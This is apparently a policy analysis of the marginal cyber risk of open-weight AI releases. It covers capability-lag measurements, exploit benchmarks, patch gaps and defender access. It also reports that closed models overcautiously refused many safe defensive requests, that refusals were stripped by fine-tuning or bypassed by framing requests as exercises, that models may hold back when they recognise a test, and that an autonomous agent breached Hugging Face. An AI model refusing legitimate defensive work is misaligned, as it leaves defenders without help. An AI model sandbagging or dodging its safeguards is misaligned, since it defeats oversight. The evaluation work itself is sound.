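The researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the answers the trainer wants. When they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell close to 0% without reducing its score on a general science test. They then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web while it worked and gave it practice on specialist questions, including some about laboratory procedures in which they had inserted mistakes. Its scores rose considerably, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It scored one point higher than the closed model o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web access.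 It was still worse than experts at finding errors in procedures.

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a solver breaks into a practice program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, where training raised the score only slightly, within the margin of error. The original model had never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Web searches rarely turned up anything useful. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. On five simulated networks, every model failed completely unless the researchers gave it hints.

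To solve 75% of the professional puzzles, gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts at each, which is realistic only for a well-funded attacker whose failures would go unnoticed.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss was small. According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests before the release. The researchers compared gpt-oss with several open-weight models in biology but only with o3 in cybersecurity, which leaves a gap in the evidence on cyber risk. Later figures from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, partly fill this gap. Unmodified gpt-oss solved 49.5% of Cybench, against 35.5% for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1, and scored 42.2% against 36.0% on CVE-Bench, a test based on known software flaws. These results suggest that gpt-oss advanced open-weight cyber ability by more than "small" implies,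 but they are not conclusive because CAISI's table omits Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, two other rivals available at the time. The better support for the researchers' conclusion is that gpt-oss was poor, in absolute terms, at carrying out complete attacks.

The study may also have missed some of what gpt-oss could do. Its cyber training included no previously unknown flaws in real software, the scaffolds were basic, and nobody tried restoring the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

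These results are for a model from August 2025. Far stronger open-weight models have followed, so the study's method is now more useful than its evidence about the risk of open weights. Most newer results come from government testers, who have generally tested models as released.

### How many months behind?

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its first public measurement of this lag for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. UK AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had put it at 6 to 10 months. The new measurement covers only two models, so the evidence that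 the lag is shrinking is suggestive at best.

The testers used 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of them, while 8 required an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier.

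The other tests used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models for hacking even at its release.

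Small differences in reliability between models can become large differences in success on long attacks. Suppose one model completes each step 99% of the time and another 97% of the time, and a single failure ends the attack. Over 32 steps, the first finishes 72% of its attacks and the second 38%. Real models can recover from some errors, so the true effect is smaller. Long attacks also require a model to keep track of what it has learned and follow a plan for hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, and UK AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long task.

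Part of the difference may also come from release dates. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. An open-weight model that falls just short of Opus 4.6 is matched to Opus 4.5 instead, which adds about three months to its measured lag. UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, using 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) in one attempt on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

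CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 by a different route. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines scores from several benchmarks using item response theory, which examiners developed to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI's charts use a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91% chance. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was close to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, a lag of four months, and close to GPT-5.2 in overall ability, a lag of six months. A model's overall lag is therefore a poor substitute for its lag in cybersecurity.

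The research group Epoch AI found a longer cyber lag in October 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and caution that some scores come from only a few tests. Most of the index's roughly fifteen benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026. CAISI and Epoch therefore disagree about whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking or in other areas.

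### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the government institutes UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before the company published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the best closed models and with GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model for hacking. The comparison with GLM-5.2 is closer to what an assessor of marginal risk needs.

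| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench flaws through which the model could run any code it liked | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable version of the engine and the fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The average for the closed models comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

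Kimi K3 completed all of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. The security company Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also reports a clear improvement over GLM-5.2 on long attacks, though Kimi K3 had no confirmed successes on Irregular's hardest set. Shen's headline that Kimi K3 was "well behind US rivals" was accurate, but an assessor could also have written that its release would make a noticeably better model available for anyone to download.

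Three months later Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, then published the weights in November. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from text. The company also said it had reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

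In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that, despite the reduction, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks. The smallest imitates a company network with antivirus software on every machine. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, where the model starts outside the network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. Neither model broke into the third network, which has no known weaknesses, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both did.

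The test shows that the two models are roughly comparable at this kind of attack, but it cannot show which is better, because three successes in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, notes that UK AISI did not test other skills, such as developing exploits, where Kimi K3 had been weakest.

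| Source and test | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, combined cyber score | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
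| UK AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | About 4.5 months |

These figures measure lag differently. The two institutes count from one model's release to the other's, while Epoch counts back from the date of its analysis, so its lag grows each day until a better open-weight model appears. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) shows how large this effect can be on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. The 4.5 months in the last row runs to the day Moonshot first offered the model as a service. People could not download the weights until about two weeks later, which is the date that matters for misuse nobody can monitor.

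### From months to marginal risk

A lag between the best closed models and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. If defenders can use the closed models and attackers cannot, they can find and fix weaknesses before an open-weight model gives everyone the same ability. In a marginal-risk estimate, this preparation lowers the chance that an attack succeeds after the release.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a new closed model can find 1,200 serious flaws in widely used software, and that each flaw still unfixed when an equivalent open-weight model appears will lead to $100,000 of harm.

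| Flaws fixed per month | Harm after a 7-month lag | Harm after a 4-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $106 million | $112 million |
| 100 | $50 million | $80 million |
| 300 | $0 | $0 |

Shortening the lag by three months adds $6 million of harm in the first row, $30 million in the middle row and nothing in the last. The lag is the same in every row but the added harm differs, so the lag alone cannot measure harm. An assessor has to combine it with an estimate of what defenders will do in that time.

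The calculation also assumes that safeguards stop attackers from misusing the closed model. If they don't, the harm starts earlier and the open release adds less. Defenders also need access to the closed model to prepare. Martin reports that the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, and a ban like that reduces the preparation time of the defenders it covers. But Raschka points out that AI companies may reach a given capability level privately before they release anything, so a company that shares an unreleased model with defenders can give them more time than the published lag.

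Open-weight models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays constant. UK AISI found in December that the lag had broadly held since July, but that open-weight models had become better at hacking. Closed models had made an unusually large jump in the spring, and open-weight models made the same jump after the usual delay. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight equivalents of late-2026 closed models to appear during 2027.

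A lag also does not measure what a single release adds, because two equally capable open-weight models published in the same week would have the same lag.

### Which way the tests err

Under-elicitation means that testers fail to bring out everything a model can do, so the model looks weaker than it is. UK AISI made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models in its July tests and thinks it slightly underestimated them, so the true lag may be shorter. CAISI did not test any model with its trained refusals removed. That probably made little difference on ExploitBench, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks CAISI checked, but an attacker could also train the model to hack better. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most obvious candidate for a worst-case test. UK AISI tested it as released, and if fine-tuning can restore the abilities Moonshot reduced, the December result is too low.

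A release looks safer if testers put too little effort into the new model, and more dangerous if they put too little into its rivals, as in the gpt-oss study. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, warns that testers who use outside companies to run open-weight models may get a degraded version, which makes the models look further behind than they are. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

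Tests with small computing budgets also understate what a model can do. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes tests in which GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. When the testers reran its failed tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens, that task length rose to 10.5 hours. A larger budget doesn't necessarily change how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, because closed models benefit too. When UK AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and used a larger set of tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

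But attackers have budgets in dollars, not tokens. The $85 that paid for one attempt by Opus 4.5 on a range would have paid for about 71 by DeepSeek V4-Pro. Equal token limits therefore understate the threat from a cheap model, provided it succeeds at least occasionally rather than getting stuck at the same step every time.

Contamination has the opposite effect. If a model's training data included the test questions or their answers, its score overstates its ability. When the contaminated model is the open-weight one, the lag looks shorter than it is and the release looks more dangerous. GLM-5.2 came within 6 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on a well-known public programming test, but was 36 points behind on a private one that CAISI wrote. The tests also differ in difficulty, so contamination may explain only part of the larger gap. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks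 understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. A model with a web browser can also look up solutions during a test, so OpenAI blocked the sites that contained them in the gpt-oss study.

A model may also recognise that it is taking a test. If it then holds back, testers will underestimate its abilities, and an open-weight release will look safer than it is. Testers can check for this by fine-tuning the model on similar tasks and seeing whether its score jumps. If the model instead cooperates because the task is obviously an exercise, testers will overestimate how willing it is to help with a real attack. This second error matters less for open weights, since an attacker can describe a real target as an exercise or remove the model's refusals. Presentation made a large difference in CAISI's tests, where GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious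 purpose but never refused to build exploits when the purpose was unstated.

Simulated networks without active defenders inflate estimates of the absolute harm any model could do to a well-run company. In The Last Ones, nobody investigates alerts or disconnects an infected machine, and the designers built in a route to the goal. The newer ranges have antivirus software but still no one responding to the attack. The effect of missing defenders on the lag is harder to predict because it depends on whether open or closed models are better at avoiding detection, which these tests do not measure.

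The ranges also require a model to complete every step alone, whereas a criminal using it could help when it stalls, for example by supplying a stolen password. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps out of 32 may therefore understate how much it would help a skilled gang.

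## Counting existing defences and defenders' responses

Real company networks, unlike most simulated test networks, have several safeguards between an attacker and anything valuable, and companies change those safeguards as attacks change. An assessor has to account for existing defences and for those that people will add soon enough to reduce the risk.

### Layers that fail separately or together

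Defence in depth means placing several safeguards in an attacker's path, so that a breach requires all of them to fail. Suppose the retailer has an email filter, software that blocks malicious programs on staff computers, and a monitoring system that cuts off infected machines, and that each fails against 20% of attacks. If the failures are independent, 0.8% of attacks (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get through.

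A new model that writes more convincing emails might raise the filter's failure rate to 40%. Breaches would double, but only to 16 per 1,000 attacks, because the other two layers would still stop most of what the filter missed.

The multiplication is wrong if the layers share a weakness. Suppose that in 5% of attacks the intruder has an administrator's password and can switch off all three. In the rest, each layer fails independently about 15.8% of the time. Each layer's overall failure rate is still 20%, but 54 attacks in 1,000 now succeed, nearly seven times as many as before. If the release of a model then doubles the share of attacks that exploit the common weakness, the difference is larger still:

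| Case | Failure rate of each layer | Breaches per 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent layers, before release | 20% | 8 |
| Independent layers, after release | 24% | 14 |
| Shared weakness in 5% of attacks, before release | 20% | 54 |
| Shared weakness in 10% of attacks, after release | 24% | 104 |

The release adds 6 breaches per 1,000 attacks in the first pair of rows and 50 in the second. Testing each layer separately would not reveal this difference, because the layers' individual failure rates are the same in both pairs. The assessor therefore needs to find out what the layers share, such as an administrator account or a supplier, and test them together against a complete attack.

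Some defences keep working when a particular fix is late. For this reason, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on a programme that gives defenders early access to a powerful model, recommends secure default settings, two-factor authentication, and detailed logs.

### The argument from open-source software

People who favour open release often argue that it helps defenders more than attackers, drawing on two practices in computer security. Open-source projects publish their code. The legal scholar Peter Swire argued in 2004 that this helps defenders more than hackers, because software flaws are hard to keep secret and public knowledge of them prompts programmers to fix them. Security researchers also publish flaws they find after warning the software's maker. By convention they wait 90 days or, if a fix arrives sooner, about 45 days after the fix.

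People applied the same reasoning to AI in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 and released it in stages. Two master's students at Brown University recreated the model and published their version to show that withholding the original was futile. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, defended releasing another language model by comparing it to security research, in which people need access to dangerous tools to guard against them.

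Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine whether this analogy holds. They consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. They also consider whether the knowledge is new to defenders, how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it would spread.

Software flaws do well on these criteria. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. By contrast, when a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, the only complete solution was to replace the lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe expect many misuses of AI to be as hard to fix as the locks, because AI often exploits social habits. For example, criminals who clone a chief executive's voice exploit people's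 habit of recognising each other by voice, which a software update can't change.

We can apply their criteria to model weights:

| | Report of one software flaw | Weights of a hacking model | Weights of a voice-cloning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get it anyway? | Often, because others can find the same flaw | Only if they can get an equally good model | Only if they can get an equally good model |
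| What do defenders learn? | What to fix | Nothing until they run it on their own code | That a voice is poor proof of identity |
| How does a solution spread? | One update | Many fixes from many maintainers | People and banks change how they check identity |

Hacking is therefore one of the areas where the analogy works best, since the weaknesses are in code, which people can repair. But a flaw report concerns one flaw and goes first to someone who can fix it, while a weight release gives everyone at once a tool for finding flaws that nobody has listed yet. Swire's argument doesn't transfer easily either, because open-source software gets safer when its users install the repaired version, and a criminal has no reason to replace a model with a safer one.

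Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and argue that researchers should choose the rule they want the whole field to follow. Their analysis is preliminary and predates models that are useful for hacking, so it is more useful as a checklist than for judging any current release.

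### How quickly attackers can use a published fix

Even for software, the case for disclosure depends on users receiving a fix before attackers learn how to exploit the flaw. Open-source projects usually add a fix to their public code before they ship the update that contains it. The time between the fix becoming visible and reaching users is called the patch gap.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could exploit this gap in Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 each version of the browser, some simple tools and the information public on that version's release day. They told it to look for fixes that had not reached users yet, and it then worked without further help, according to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026).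 To succeed, it had to build a web page that could steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. The researchers allowed it up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. They spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early experiments and building a realistic offline environment. They spent about the same on Google Chrome without success, though they caution that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might change that.

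The six successes are not independent, because all the attacks on the most recent versions used the same unpublished flaw to get past the browser's remaining protections. The researchers reported the flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make later attacks of this kind harder.

Closed models could already do similar work. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes into working attacks. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* reports that the first was ready within an hour of the fix becoming public, 18 days before the corrected browser shipped. Epoch AI's study shows that people can now do this with a model anyone can download. No provider blocked the work, although the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

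An assessor who counts software updates as a layer of defence therefore has to compare how quickly users receive a fix with how quickly attackers can exploit the flaw. If a fix is public for 28 days before users receive it, they are at risk for 7 days when attackers need 21 days to exploit the flaw, and for 26 days when attackers need only 2. Cutting the delay to a week would remove the risk from the slower attackers but still leave users exposed to the faster ones for 5 days.

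Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough. They recommend that developers keep fixes private until they can ship them. According to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, Mozilla already restricts access to its reports on security bugs until most users have updated. However, the repaired code can still reveal the flaw.

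Secrecy also gives defenders limited protection. Mythos Preview built complete attacks from 8 of 21 Windows fixes without access to the source code, though Epoch AI has not tested whether open-weight models can do this. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, before a public fix existed. Madhavapeddy argues that open-source projects need to fix and release software faster because embargoes on flaw reports no longer work as well, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

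Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence, and their results could not support one. The tests ran offline, so nobody had to lure victims to the page or avoid detection. The $1,000 excludes the preparation, although a criminal who had done it once could reuse or sell it. The researchers also measured only how the model could help an attacker. Mozilla uses AI models to find and fix flaws in Firefox, and a flaw that it removes before release never creates a patch gap. The study is good evidence for raising the estimated chance that an attack succeeds in the days before an update arrives, but not for changing the other factors in an estimate of annual harm.

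### When closed models refuse to help defenders

Open-weight models also help defenders by answering requests that closed services block. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers built 430 tasks from software flaws and made three separate requests about each, asking for an explanation of the flaw, a demonstration that it was real, and a working attack. Security experts rated how much of an attacker's work each demonstration would do. The researchers counted requests for explanations and less dangerous demonstrations as safe and the rest as risky, giving 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

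Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, refused at most 10 of the 1,290 requests. On the tasks where the researchers could check the results, the open-weight models succeeded at 62% to 68% of the safe requests and 59% to 64% of the risky ones.

The 28% figure mostly reflects refused demonstrations, because all five of the strict models refused every demonstration, and the 157 "safe" ones make up 27% of the safe requests. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the five, refused only 5 of the 430 requests for an explanation. Whether it was too cautious depends mainly on which demonstrations count as safe, and pairs of experts disagreed about that 18% of the time, approximately. Claude Opus 5.5 was more clearly overcautious, since it also refused nearly half of the requests for an explanation.

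The companies' filters, not the models themselves, produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. A company can relax a filter for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, and Anthropic has a programme that does this for security professionals. Defenders who qualify and apply before they need access can therefore get some of the benefit of open weights without a release.

The filters also lower the closed-model baseline, since the five strict models completed none of the risky tasks. But the researchers did not try hard to bypass the safeguards. On a smaller set of tasks, just adding an innocent context, such as a lab assignment, reduced GPT-5.6 Terra's refusals of risky requests from 54.5% to as low as 20.8%.

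Model refusals hindered defenders in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later said that its own models had caused the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own servers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and no stolen credentials left the company.

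Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The case also shows why release decisions need a baseline for measuring benefits. GLM-5.2 was already public and good enough for this job. A developer considering a new release can count as a benefit only defensive work that existing open-weight models, or closed models with approved access, could not do equally well.

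### Early access and the shortage of fixes

A developer can also give defenders a model before attackers can use anything like it. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model.

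What defenders achieve during the capability lag, which UK AISI put at 4 to 7 months for hacking, depends less on how many flaws they find than on how many they fix. The figures for open-source software that Anthropic published on 2 November show how far apart the two can be:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
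| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including unreviewed findings | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of what Anthropic reported. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure of 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck counted only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the higher figure of 629 includes every fix that Anthropic knows maintainers have released. He also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Neither figure includes the flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and repair in their own products, so outsiders can't judge the whole programme from them.

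The criticism about workload is harder to dismiss. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were of low severity, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic reported in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down, and that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. GitHub and Microsoft tried sending fewer, better reports in a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, as described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026).

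Companies that repair their own code can fix flaws faster because they don't have to wait for volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a code-scanning product for businesses, customers used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws. An assessor should therefore use separate repair rates for commercial and volunteer-run software, and not assume that a better flaw-finding model speeds up repairs in either.

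### Defenders who cannot keep up

Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in June. It chose those where an attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a dangerous model, and it helps small companies that use the partners' software, but it doesn't protect software that small companies wrote for themselves. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* similarly notes that open-source maintainers have long lacked security tools that large organisations could afford.

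Publishing the weights would remove the need for an invitation, but a dentist's office is unlikely to have the hardware to run the model or the staff to check its findings. A criminal group, by contrast, needs only a few skilled people to attack many such offices.

Abandoned software has no maintainer to receive a report or write a fix. A user with the source code could ask a model to repair a private copy, but other users would stay vulnerable and might not know it. Even active projects sometimes add a fix to their main code but leave it out of a released version that people use. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses research into these omissions. They used to be very hard to find but are now easy to find, so an attacker could look for them too.

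Other organisations receive a fix but are slow to install it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10,000 companies use a program and attackers can exploit a flaw two days after its fix comes out. If 8,000 companies install the fix after 7 days and 2,000 take 180 days, the first group is at risk for a combined 40,000 company-days and the second for 356,000, so the slower fifth of companies accounts for about 90% of the exposure.

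Cutting the fast companies' delay from 7 days to 3 reduces total exposure by only 8%, while cutting the slow companies' delay from 180 days to 90 reduces it by 45%. An assessor who uses the typical company's delay, 7 days in this example, would miss most of the exposure, and the error would be larger if attackers looked for easy targets.

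## A full assessment of one release: GLM-5.3

Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, published the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August 2026. This assessment considers the threat that criminals or small groups will use the model to find and exploit flaws in other people's software. Such attackers have at most about ten skilled people, several months and $1 million, which puts them at RAND's OC3 level or below. Threats from intelligence agencies, or from scammers who only want a model to write their emails, would need separate assessments.

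### Two weeks of delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence. That licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model.

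Two weeks may be long enough to test a model, but it is too short to fix the software flaws the model finds. Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. At that rate, maintainers would have needed Z.ai's reports on the first day to finish in time, and their users would still have had to install the updates.

According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2, which the company published in June, and all of the improvement came from post-training. The cyber ability was emergent, according to the card, and developed faster than Z.ai expected. Z.ai must have expected some improvement, though, because Axios reports that the company deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks.

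Because GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base, anyone with enough money and expertise could in principle have trained the GLM-5.2 weights released in June to a level similar to GLM-5.3's. A test of GLM-5.2 as released therefore understated what its weights could be trained to do. Small criminal groups probably could not have done that training, so for them the added capability came from the August release of GLM-5.3.

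### Building exploits

The best-documented results come from ExploitBench, the test based on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model earns up to 16 points per flaw, with full marks for an attack that can run any code. The percentages below are shares of the maximum score.

| Tester | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Closed model | Attempts per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 54.4% | 24.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Not given |
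| CAISI | About 61% | 24% | Leading US models: 76% on average | Best of three for GLM-5.3 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 52.1% | 21.0% | Claude Opus 4.8: 32.6% | One |

Z.ai's figures for its own models come from KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, and the Mythos 5 score comes from Baptista and Chen's coverage of the launch for Reuters. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

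Japan's institute almost reached the opposite conclusion. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16 in the first run, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The testers found from the logs that the model had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 flaws. They then changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning, for example by sending its earlier reasoning back to it at each turn. On the second run, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37. The testers changed all three settings together, so they don't know which one mattered most.

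An assessor who stopped after the first run would have reported that the release added nothing. On 2 October, the institute published a note, based on GLM-5.2, concluding that the ability to build advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It published its results for GLM-5.3 on 30 October.

In the second run, GLM-5.3 reached the top tier on eight flaws, meaning it could either run any code (seven flaws) or control which instruction the program executed next (one). Opus 4.8 reached that tier on one flaw and GLM-5.2 on none. The whole run took 74 hours and cost about $679 at list prices, or roughly $85 for each top-tier result, which even an amateur could afford. But the institute tested the JavaScript engine without the browser's other protections, which an attacker would also have to get past.

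Anthropic published its analysis on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that GLM-5.3, like Claude Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without human help. In 410 attempts each, GLM-5.3 built 50 working exploits and Mythos Preview built 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The difference of 1.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance. On this measure, an open-weight model caught up in under five months with the model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release in April.

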